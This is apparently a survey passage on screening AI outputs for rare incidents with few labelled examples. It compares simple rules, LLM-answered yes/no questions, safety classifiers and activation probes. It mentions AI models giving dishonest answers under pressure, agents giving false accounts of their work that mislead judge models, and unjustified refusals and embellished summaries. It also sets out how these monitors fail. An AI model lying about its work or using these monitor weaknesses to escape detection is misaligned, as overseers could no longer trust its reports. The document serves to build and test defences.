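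Laskey and Martignon, in *Comparing Fast and Frugal Trees and Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment*, compared two kinds of fast-and-frugal tree (zig-zag and max) with naive Bayes, logistic regression and CART. They trained each method on 15%, 50% or 90% of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset. Naive Bayes was the most accurate at every training size, but only slightly, and they call the performance of all five methods "remarkably similar". More complex Bayesian models did no better than naive Bayes. According to Woike and colleagues, the zig-zag tree beat logistic regression and CART when the methods were trained on only 15% of the patients.

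Unlike most such contests, these medical ones had as few positives as a typical incident file. The smallest training set had nine patients. By a rough calculation from the sizes and base rates of the 11 datasets, the 15% samples contained between about 3 and 40 patients from the rarer class, with a median of about 13. However, the more common class was nearly as scarce. In screening, thousands of harmless outputs would be available for estimating how often each cue appears without a problem, and the medical results don't show which methods would gain most from that.

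Woike and colleagues used the same datasets to test nine ways of building a tree against naive Bayes and profile memorisation, which looks up each exact combination of cues. For the last two, they plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Each tree has only one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate, so it appears as a single point. Of the 99 points (nine kinds of tree on 11 datasets), 74 lay above the curve for profile memorisation, 19 lay on it and six lay below. On nine of the datasets, most trees did about as well as naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate.

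On accuracy alone, the zig-zag trees no longer beat profile memorisation, although they had looked good on the plots. The trees that take prevalence into account were the most accurate, because favouring the more common class raises accuracy. The plots are therefore more useful than the accuracy figures for choosing a screening tree.

On two of the 11 datasets, every method did about as well as chance, presumably because the cues had little to do with the outcome. These datasets provide no evidence about which method is better, and including them makes any average difference between the methods look smaller.

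Simulations help explain when each simple rule does well. Woike and colleagues report that in simulations by Luan and colleagues, fast-and-frugal trees beat more complex models when training samples were small, and came close to rules that follow the majority of cues. In another simulation, of investors choosing between business plans, weighting the cues equally worked best when all the cues were equally good. The fast-and-frugal tree did very badly in that case, but it beat every other method when a few cues were much better than the rest.

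### Stronger rivals and the threshold problem

Ordinary logistic regression and CART are fairly weak benchmarks for a simple rule when data are scarce. The developers of the FFTrees package therefore tested their trees against a wider range of models, including penalised regression, a random forest (which averages many trees grown on random parts of the data) and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes). They used ten public datasets, trained on half of each, repeated every test 100 times and measured balanced accuracy.

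The table gives the overall averages and the results for three datasets of particular interest. The numbers of positives are approximate.

| Dataset | Positives in training | Fast-and-frugal tree | Logistic regression | Penalised regression | Naive Bayes | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (280 cues) | 10 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Audiology (70 cues) | 11 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
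| Yeast (9 cues) | 119 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The support vector machine had the highest average, 0.86, but it crashed on the arrhythmia and audiology data. The fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85 on the eight datasets that the support vector machine completed.

The two datasets with about ten training positives don't support a general rule. Ordinary regression was close to chance on the arrhythmia data, as expected with 280 cues and ten positives. On the audiology data, with 70 cues and 11 positives, it beat every other method, which few statisticians would have predicted. Penalised regression did slightly better than the tree on both datasets.

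The method used to build the tree mattered more than the choice between a tree and another type of model. The results above are for trees built with ifan, the package's default method. Trees built with max and zig-zag averaged only 0.64 and 0.75.

The threshold may explain much of the tree's apparent clear win on the yeast data. The package chose the tree with the best balanced accuracy on the training data. The rival models ran with default settings, under which a model normally flags a case only if its predicted probability of being positive is above 50%. When only 16% of cases are positive, that threshold misses many of them, which lowers balanced accuracy.

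The 200 agent reports show how large this effect can be:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, 50% threshold | Balanced accuracy, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.2% | 91.3% |
| Ridge (λ = 1) | 65.0% | 91.3% |

The liberal tree also scores 91.3%. It appears 26 points better than ridge regression at the default threshold, but the two make identical decisions when the threshold is 10%. A penalty makes the problem worse because it pulls the probabilities of suspicious reports down towards the prevalence, which may be why penalised regression did worse than ordinary regression on the yeast data.

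### Finding defective code

The contest that most resembles output screening comes from software engineering. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, tried to predict which parts of ten Java programs would turn out to have defects after release. They used about 20 measurements of the code as cues, such as its length and how many other parts it depends on. They trained each method on earlier versions of a program and tested it on the latest one. This is a more realistic test than a random split, because a screening rule also has to work on outputs produced after the rule is written.

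The share of defective parts in the test versions ranged from 2% to 99%. The lowest share was in jEdit, a text editor, where about ten of 492 parts were defective. But in half of the programs, most parts were defective, so those results have little relevance to rare problems.

The fast-and-frugal trees had four cues each. For each program, the software built all 16 possible arrangements of exits and kept the one with the best score on the training data. One of the scores was a distance from perfect performance:

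distance = √([(1 − sensitivity)² + (false-alarm rate)²] / 2)

A perfect rule has a distance of 0, and a rule that flags everything has a distance of 0.71. With very few exceptions, the trees had shorter distances than logistic regression, naive Bayes, a clustering method and a support vector machine.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the trees outperform the state of the art, but the comparison favoured the trees in two ways. First, the software selected each tree for its distance score, while the competing methods were trained in their usual way and only tested on that score. Second, two of the four competing methods came from the bottom half of an earlier study's ranking. That study had sorted 32 methods into four tiers of performance, and Chen and colleagues picked one at random from each tier.

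A short distance also doesn't guarantee a usable screen. The rule in the first table of the opening section, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, has a distance of only 0.08, but its precision is 3.5%.

Another of their scores is closer to what an operator needs. It measures how quickly inspectors would find defects, per line read, if they read the code in order of predicted risk. The trees beat the rivals on this score too, although again the software had selected them for it.

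The trees also did well at predicting how long developers would take to close a reported issue. There were 56 tests, one for each combination of eight projects and seven time limits, and the trees outperformed all the competing methods in 43 of them. The competing methods here were ones that a recent study in that field had recommended, including random forests.

The most common arrangement of exits in the defect contest flags at the first cue, passes at the next three, and flags whatever is left. The software chose it in 14 of 40 cases. It would suit incidents that come in one obvious form and one subtle form, since the first cue catches the obvious incidents and the remaining cues clear harmless items. Chen and colleagues suggest that software data falls into a few separate clumps like these, which a single weighted sum describes poorly.

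### How fair the contests were

The table compares the main contests on three points that matter for screening.

| Contest | Share of positives | Penalised regression among the rivals? | How the score weighed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Şimşek and Buckmann, 63 datasets | Balanced pairs | No | Only one kind of error |
| Laskey and Martignon, 11 medical datasets | 26% to 84% | No | Every patient counts equally |
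| FFTrees developers, ten datasets | 10% to 61% | Yes | Both classes count equally |
| Chen and colleagues, ten Java programs | 2% to 99% | No | Both error rates count equally |

Only the FFTrees package contest included penalised regression, where it tied with the simple trees on average. The cue rules' wins over unpenalised regression are therefore weak evidence that they would beat the penalised model a careful analyst would build from a few positive cases.

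None of the contests weighted misses and false alarms realistically. Plain accuracy counts them equally. Balanced accuracy weights them according to the class sizes, so with 20 positives and 9,980 negatives, one miss lowers the score as much as 499 false alarms. The right weighting for an operator may match neither measure, and using it could change which method wins.

The treatment of numerical cues also affected the results. In the medical contests, the researchers split every numerical cue at its median for all the methods, which removed information that logistic regression could have used. Median splits also suit rare problems badly, because a cue present in half of all outputs cannot have a precision above twice the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that limit is 0.4%, even if every positive has the cue. In the defect contest, only the trees needed numerical cues to be split, so only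 they lost information this way. The FFTrees package avoids median splits by searching for the best cut-off for each cue, though that search can overfit when there are few positives.

### Models that learn from synthetic tables first

The statistical models so far start from scratch on each new dataset, apart from a penalty that somebody has to set. A newer kind of model is first trained on other data. The best known is TabPFN, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025. It is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a random process that links some columns to a label. For each table, the network is trained to predict hidden labels from the visible ones.

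To use the network on an incident file, an operator gives it all the labelled outputs together with the new ones. It processes them in one pass and returns a probability for each new output, without fitting any weights to the file. In Bayesian terms, the process that generated the artificial tables acts as the prior. The operator therefore doesn't have to find the right prior strength from ten positives, which addresses the difficulty that Parpart and colleagues left open.

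TabPFN's developers reported that it was more accurate than carefully tuned tree-based methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows, and later versions accept larger tables. A file of 10,000 outputs is within that range, but an average over benchmark datasets is weak evidence of how well TabPFN performs when only 20 of those outputs are positives.

The prior is also general. The 2025 version uses the values in the table but not the meanings of the columns, so it cannot use the fact that an error missing from a report is a warning sign. It has to learn the direction of each cue from the positives, whereas the author of a tally can supply it. An operator could test whether that matters by hiding some of the known incidents and counting how many each method ranks in, for example, its top 100 outputs. With ten hidden incidents, a result of eight against six could easily be due to chance.

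## Experiments with yes/no questions answered by a language model

Unlike TabPFN, a language model can use what the cues mean. It can suggest cues that ought to matter for a problem, then read thousands of outputs and record which cues each one has.

### How the method works

Most of the experiments follow the same four steps:

1. Someone gives a language model a description of the problem, often with some labelled examples, and asks for yes/no questions that might separate positives from negatives.
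2. A language model answers every question for every output. Each answer becomes a cue.
3. Software removes questions that nearly duplicate others or that don't help to separate the labelled examples.
4. The remaining answers go into a tally, a tree or a regression, just as if a person had recorded them.

For the 200 agent reports, the model might ask whether a report mentions a test that the log doesn't contain, which is cue A.

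Much less then has to be learned from the labels. A regression on the words of each report must learn from ten positives which of several thousand words matter, and whether each suggests a problem or the absence of one. The model's questions already contain most of that knowledge, since anyone who asks about a missing test expects "yes" to be a bad sign. The ten positives are needed only to help choose among a few dozen sensible questions, and perhaps to order or weight them.

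Two experiments support this explanation. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) hid the column names and the task description from language models predicting diabetes and spam, and accuracy fell substantially. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) replaced the names in eight datasets with arbitrary identifiers, and errors rose. Names could also help a model recall a public dataset from its training, but *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) checked 24 well-known datasets for signs of this and found them in only two.

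### Rule Forest

The most direct test of counting against weighting comes from finance and did not involve AI failures. In *Rule Forest*, Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to use short text profiles to predict which start-up founders would succeed. Success meant a sale or stock-market listing at more than $500 million, or raising more than $500 million from investors. Of the 8,204 founders in the evaluation set, 158 (1.9%) succeeded.

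GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the questions. It was given 25 prompts, each with 20 founders, about half of them successful where possible, and a request for ten questions. This produced 240 usable questions, which software reduced to 62 by removing those with similar meanings. A check on separate founders then removed 12 that did no better than chance. Typical questions were whether the founder had held a senior post at an earlier start-up and whether the founder was in California.

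The same model then answered the questions for every founder. Software ranked the questions by F0.5, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity but gives more weight to precision. Cross-validation determined how many questions to keep and how many yeses to require. The typical scorecard had eight questions and flagged founders with at least six yeses.

The main competing method was an elastic net, a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. It used answers to questions from the same pool.

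| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight scorecard | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.097 |
| Elastic net on the same questions | 11.2% | 6.6% | 0.098 |
| Direct verdict from OpenAI's o3, shown four examples | 7.7% | 19.6% | 0.088 |
| Decision tree built by a language model | 6.8% | 9.5% | 0.071 |
| Elastic net on keyword features | 7.1% | 5.5% | 0.066 |

Griffin and colleagues conclude that equal weights did not measurably reduce accuracy. But the 95% interval for the difference in F0.5 runs from −0.032 to 0.035, about a third of the score in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

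The scorecard's shortlist of about 120 founders contained roughly 13 of the 158 successes. An investor can accept missing the rest, but an operator looking for serious incidents usually can't. The results don't show which method would do better at a sensitivity of 80% or 90%.

Griffin and colleagues also reran both methods with fewer successes by shrinking the sample and keeping the success rate at 1.9%. With 15 successes, the scorecard still scored 0.088, while the elastic net fell to 0.043. The elastic net's choice of questions also became unstable. On average, two training folds shared only 13% of its chosen questions, compared with 51% for the scorecard. When the success rate was 5%, the elastic net matched the scorecard at about 100 successes.

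The questions used on these samples came from separate sets of founders, in which the researchers had deliberately included many successes. The question-writing prompts alone contained perhaps 250 successes, far more examples than an operator with 15 incidents would have. The experiment therefore shows how to combine good questions when positives are few, but it doesn't test whether a model can write good questions from 15 positives.

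The elastic net's penalty also came from cross-validation, which is unreliable with so few positives. A penalty fixed in advance, or one that pulls the weights towards equal values, might have closed much of the gap.

Which model wrote the questions mattered more than the choice between counting and weighting. The scorecard's F0.5 was only 0.048 with questions from GPT-5.2, a stronger model, apparently because that model wrote far fewer distinct questions. Human knowledge may also help. Precision rose from 10.3% to 16.4% when eight questions from an experienced investor replaced eight of the model's, although the interval for the gain just includes zero.

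A second task was to predict which of 5,000 small loans on the lending site Kiva would fail to attract enough lenders, as 4.4% did. The result was similar but weaker. The elastic net did slightly better on the full data, and the scorecard did slightly better once the researchers had removed enough positives.

### Revising the questions after errors

A model can also improve its questions when shown the errors they lead to. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten questions and fitted a logistic regression with a fixed ridge penalty to its answers. They then showed the model the misclassified examples and told it which questions had contributed nothing. The model replaced the weak questions, and the cycle ran up to 15 times.

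Each of three tasks had 500 examples, 100 of them for testing. The table gives average accuracy over three random splits.

| Task | Word frequencies | First questions | Revised questions | Direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (four classes) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion (seven classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (two classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

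Asking the model directly worked best for news because the category names make their meaning clear. On credit risk, the model's direct answers were close to chance because it called 81% of applicants risky when only half of those in the test set were. The revised questions included useful thresholds, such as whether an applicant was using more than 40% of their available revolving credit.

Revising the questions improved the credit result by 3.7 points (about four applicants in a test set of 100), but the scores for the first questions varied by more than that between splits. None of the three tasks involved a rare problem. Butler and colleagues also didn't test a tally, so their results can't show whether the fitted weights helped.

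### Trees built from a model's rules

Qiu and colleagues' system, LLMT, has a language model write rules for a decision tree given only the names and types of the data columns, and no cases. The model returns at least ten rules, such as "age is at least 20", and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Software builds the tree from the top, trying the most confident rules first and using the labelled examples to choose among rules with equal confidence. The model then reviews each path through the tree and can overrule the decision that path leads to.

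With two labelled examples per class, LLMT averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight public datasets, compared with 67.6% for logistic regression and 63.7% for CART. LLMT's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, LLMT's accuracy was 76.2% with six labels, compared with 55.8% for logistic regression. With 48 labels, LLMT's accuracy was 84.0% and logistic regression's was 85.5%.

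The training samples had equal numbers from each class, and the score was plain accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about precision when positives are rare. Part of the success came from the model's final review, which raised accuracy by 8% on the diabetes data and is close to asking the model directly for a verdict. *Do You Even Need More Data?* reports that direct verdicts matched or beat two earlier systems of this general kind at every number of labels, though it didn't test LLMT.

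In Kumar and colleagues' system, a language model writes each rule as a short program, so no language model has to read new cases. This makes screening cheaper and avoids the errors a language model would make when answering questions about those cases. When the model and a conventional rule-learning program were given the same samples of up to 100 examples at a time, the model's rules had fewer errors at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, the error rate was 22.5% for the model's rules and 23.4% for the conventional program's. When the conventional program could use all the training data, it matched the model's rules at about 500 examples.

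*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) fitted trees to a language model's answers. The answers can be yes, no or "unknown", which matters when a log is incomplete. Rule Forest counts missing information as "no". The main test was to decide whether a written rule, such as one about tax credits, applied to a person's situation. On 8,276 test cases, the tree was 67.7% accurate and used about three questions per case, compared with 68.2% accuracy when the same model decided directly.

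The tree needed 5,243 labelled cases for fitting and another 2,256 for suggesting new questions, far more than an incident file contains. Its accuracy also depended heavily on which model answered the questions. A tree fitted to another model's answers was only 47.9% accurate when used with this model's answers. The two models interpreted the questions differently. One question got a "yes" from one model in 199 of the 5,243 cases and from the other in 2,156. An operator who upgrades the model behind a screen should retest the whole rule.

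A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to screening with few positives. A Chinese advertising policy bans claims that a product makes people taller, but exempts claims about children's development. When asked about the whole clause at once, the model caught all 18 violations among 65 listings, but raised 24 false alarms. Gao and colleagues then split the clause into two questions, one about the claim and one about the exemption. With this change, the model raised 5 false alarms but missed 3 violations. They based the two-question tree on the wording of the policy, so they needed no labelled positives to build it.

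### Asking for a verdict

The simplest alternative to fitting a rule is for an operator to write a policy that defines the problem and ask a language model for a verdict on each output under that policy. In the experiments that tried both approaches, neither was consistently more accurate. Direct verdicts did better on news topics and worse on credit risk, with no clear difference for founders or written rules.

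In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, among other cases. In a test that applied several policies at once, the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI developed it (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better.

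Later results suggest that far fewer labels are sometimes enough. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared trained classifiers with Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 that gives a probability for each option a user lists. One classifier overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech. It needed 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests, and on another it never clearly overtook Jev. These totals include labels from every class. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 250 outputs would probably contain no positives.

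Trained classifiers still did clearly better in some fields. On texts about armed conflict, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the best trained model and 65.9% for the best commercial model without training examples. On harmful chatbot replies in 11 categories, *BELLS-O* (2026) reports detection rates of 71% to 99% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 85% to 100% for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard, a dedicated safety classifier. A strict setting may also raise more false alarms, which detection rates don't measure.

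Few of these tests have a realistic prevalence. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its benchmark includes 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, 2.7% of them unsafe. Given the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% and a sensitivity of 67%, though with so few unsafe posts, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 84%. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 100% but a sensitivity of only 12%.

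Models flagged roughly half as many posts when the policy gave detailed rules and exceptions as when it gave short definitions of each category. Gemini did about as well with examples of past decisions as with the written policy, but it needed ten examples for each category. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, did worse than the general model it came from, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

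Even with a good policy, precision may be too low to be useful when the problem is much rarer. The MagicSchool judges also had written instructions, but nearly all their flags were false alarms.

### Where the questions and answers go wrong

Questions can overfit a few incidents just as weights can, because some irrelevant questions may get a "yes" for every known incident by chance. The risk is greater if the model has been shown those incidents, because its questions may be about whatever they happen to share, such as a product name. Even in Rule Forest, which used a separate set of founders for writing questions, both the scorecard and the elastic net overfitted when there were few successes.

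Writing the questions from a policy or a description of the problem, before the model sees any incidents, avoids part of this. If the model needs examples, an operator with ten incidents can leave one out, have the model write the questions from the other nine, and check whether the resulting rule flags the tenth. Repeating this for each incident tests the whole procedure. Griffin and colleagues found it too expensive to rewrite their questions for every training fold, but ten repetitions with a sample of the negatives should cost much less.

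The model's answers can be wrong too. Griffin and colleagues didn't check theirs, and Butler and colleagues warn that inaccurate answers can corrupt a rule that looks transparent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that wrongly accepted 10.4% of checklist items that were absent but wrongly rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

Wrong "yes" answers are especially harmful when positives are rare. If a cue is truly present in 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, and prevalence is 0.2%, flagging every output with that cue gives a precision of 15%. If the model also answers "yes" for 10.4% of the outputs without the cue, precision falls to 1.6%. The errors may be concentrated in a few questions. In the checklist study, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so checking a sample of answers to each question could show which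 ones to reword or drop.

Requiring several yeses helps only if the errors are fairly independent. Each of three such questions would get a wrong "yes" for about 11% of negatives. If the answers were independent, only 3.5% of negatives would get at least two yeses. If the model made the same mistakes on all three questions, the figure would still be 11%. This could happen if an agent's false account of its work misled the model on every question. Kumar and colleagues mention a real case in which investigators of an AI hacking incident used simple text patterns to sort messages, after finding that language models described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

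It isn't clear how strongly one model's answers to different questions depend on each other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay colours the scores for separate qualities. The paper found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in language models than in trained human raters, but treated the question as unresolved.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 language-reasoning questions. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

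k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

An operator can measure the false-alarm rate at each threshold by running the questions on several thousand of the plentiful negatives and counting how many get two, three or four yeses. This rate includes the effect of mistakes the questions share. The operator can then choose a threshold that flags no more outputs than reviewers have time to check, and save the few positives for checking how many incidents it would catch.

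## Experiments training detectors on a handful of flagged outputs

Yes/no questions reduce each output to a few dozen cues. A probe is a small classifier that instead uses a language model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers contain. Later work adapted them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

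### How a probe learns a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers. Training a simple probe takes three steps:

1. Run the model on every labelled output and save the activations from one layer.
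2. Average them over the tokens, so that each output becomes a single list of 8,192 numbers, called x below.
3. Learn a direction, which is a set of 8,192 weights that makes the weighted sum of x higher for positives than for negatives.

The probe then scores new outputs with the same weighted sum. The language model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the output, but if it is, its activations have already been computed and running the probe takes almost no extra compute.

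There are several ways to learn the direction. In this table, m₊ and m₋ are the average activations of the positives and the negatives, and aₜ is the list of activations for token t.

| Detector | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | (m₊ − m₋) · x | Two averages |
| Linear probe | w · x + b | 8,192 weights, fitted together |
| Attention probe | Sum of αₜ (v · aₜ) over all tokens | 16,384 weights: v scores each token, and a second direction sets its share αₜ |

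The class-average rule treats each of the 8,192 numbers separately, much as naive Bayes treats cues. A linear probe is a logistic regression, so it also accounts for how much the numbers vary and how they overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a fitted direction can separate the classes better when their averages don't give the best dividing line.

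Suppose x had only two numbers, independent and normally distributed within each class, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and both were one unit higher on average among positives. The class-average rule weights them equally and has an AUC of 0.61. The best direction gives the second, noisier number one twenty-fifth as much weight as the first and has an AUC of 0.76. Finding that direction requires estimating the spread, but this can be done mostly with the plentiful negatives if positives vary in a similar way.

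A linear probe trained on 10 positives and 340 negatives can easily overfit, because it has 8,192 weights and only 350 labels. It will almost certainly separate the two classes even if the labels are random, so it needs a regularization penalty.

A probe can still work with so few positives because most of the learning happened when the language model was trained. If some direction in the model's activations already tracks spam, the labelled examples are needed only to find it.

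### A few positives and many negatives

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, which Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim first presented at a 2025 workshop, tests conditions much like those of an incident file. They trained each probe on 1 to 150 positives, once with all the available negatives and once with an equal number of negatives.

In the first task, the probes had to pick out spam among emails read by Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight Google model. The full training set had 1,750 harmless emails. In the second, they had to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The questions came from MASK, a benchmark that first checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else, for example by mentioning that the user's boss insists on a wrong date. The full training set had 340 honest answers.

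Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 probes, including linear, class-average and attention probes. Other probes in the comparison used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers fixed the penalties in advance because someone with only a handful of positive examples has none to spare for tuning.

The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC at 1 to 10 positives.

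| Test set | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

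The gains are compatible with Wang's proof that the number of positives limits what a model can learn. Balanced training with five positives uses only five negatives, so the average negative is as uncertain as the average positive. Unlimited negatives would reduce the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages as much as doubling the positives in balanced training would, but the first 50 negatives would provide most of that reduction. The experiment compared only balanced training and training on all 1,750 negatives, so it doesn't show how many negatives were needed.

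In the text-message test, probes trained on emails were used to find spam among phone messages, and the extra negatives reduced their sensitivity. The probes may have fit the harmless emails too closely. An operator who trains a probe on negatives from one product and uses it to screen another runs the same risk.

Probes on larger models seemed to need fewer positive examples. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, probes on larger models usually did better with 1 to 10 positives than those on smaller models, although there were exceptions.

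Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test the probes on things the model knew, so their spam test used only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly. Asking Gemma would therefore have given a perfect score. The results don't show whether a probe can find problems that the model itself would miss, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new, complex kinds of misbehaviour.

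The averages also cover the five probes that did best on the test data, and an operator could not have identified those probes beforehand. Half the examples in each test set were positive, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about precision when problems are rare.

### Which probe to train

The attention probe, which has the most parameters to estimate, had a lower AUC on email spam when trained with many negatives. It often reached high sensitivity after balanced training.

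McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained six kinds of probe to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The training conversations were written by a language model, and the probes were tested on other datasets, most of them real. The probe that averages the activations did best on small training sets, and the attention probe moved slightly ahead with more data.

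The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model prompted to judge the conversations. On the balanced test sets, the probe's rates imply a precision of about 98%, but precision would fall to about 8% if only 0.2% of conversations were high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues had also removed ambiguous conversations from the tests, which an operator can't do with real traffic.

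*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no average improvement at any training size or share of positives. Autoencoders had seemed promising for scarce data because a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. The study used 113 datasets with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, and a separate test varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes included.

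With 4 to 12 training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues validated each method by leaving out two examples at a time. At the smallest sizes, most methods got a perfect score, so validation could not separate them and a tie-break rule chose the winner. An operator with only a few positives would face the same problem, so it makes sense to choose a simple probe in advance. With plentiful, balanced data, logistic regression with a ridge penalty was most often the best method.

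In the same datasets, a probe can learn an incidental difference between the classes instead of the intended one. In one dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a single autoencoder feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A probe is more likely to make this mistake when its positive and negative examples come from different sources.

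### Synthetic positives

A language model can write extra positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked it for new ones, rejecting any batch that contained exact duplicates.

For the five best probes, adding one synthetic email for each real one worked best. AUC rose by 0.026 and sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate by 10.4 points, roughly the gain from doubling the number of real positives. Across all 13 probes, adding two synthetic emails for each real one worked best on average. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made results worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. People who read the synthetic emails found that some were very similar to each other.

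Too many synthetic emails hurt class-average probes badly. Expanding five real positives to 100 with synthetic emails makes the average 95% synthetic, so the probe is tuned to the kind of spam GPT-4o-mini writes. With more synthetic emails, linear probes improved moderately and then levelled off, while autoencoder probes kept improving even at the highest expansion.

Synthetic data can also be generated from a description of the problem instead of a few incidents. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent a wide range of situations, then write conversations in different tones, lengths and languages. Adding 32 real conversations, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes trained on this data. Even with 256 real conversations, probes that were also trained on the synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real conversations alone.

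The first synthetic conversations relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers changed the procedure and filtered the results. This didn't remove the problem completely. The finished probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

The number of synthetic examples a probe needs depends on how varied the problem is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive, for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and whether a reply followed the user's instructions. The table shows the median number of examples needed to reach half of the total improvement, and how much of the improvement remained when the training data excluded the kind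 of case being tested.

| Target | Examples for half the improvement | Improvement left without that kind: synthetic data | Improvement left without that kind: real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | 164 | About 67% | 51% |

Detecting instruction-following failures took far more examples because these failures have little in common. Training a probe on an unjustified refusal does little to help it detect an embellished summary. When Checkervarty trained and tested on a single kind of case, 7 to 11 synthetic examples were typically enough for half the improvement, whatever the target.

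A probe trained on ten incidents of one kind may therefore begin to detect that kind but miss almost all incidents of other kinds. An operator can test this by training the probe on one kind of incident and checking whether it ranks the other kinds above ordinary outputs.

These small numbers exclude the 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per target that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Those conversations came from the same sources as the test data. Someone with only a handful of incidents would have to decide in advance how long to train.

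### Small text classifiers

An operator can also train a separate text classifier built on an encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. The operator can leave the encoder unchanged and fit a logistic regression to those numbers, which is much like training a probe, or fine-tune the encoder, which means estimating millions of weights.

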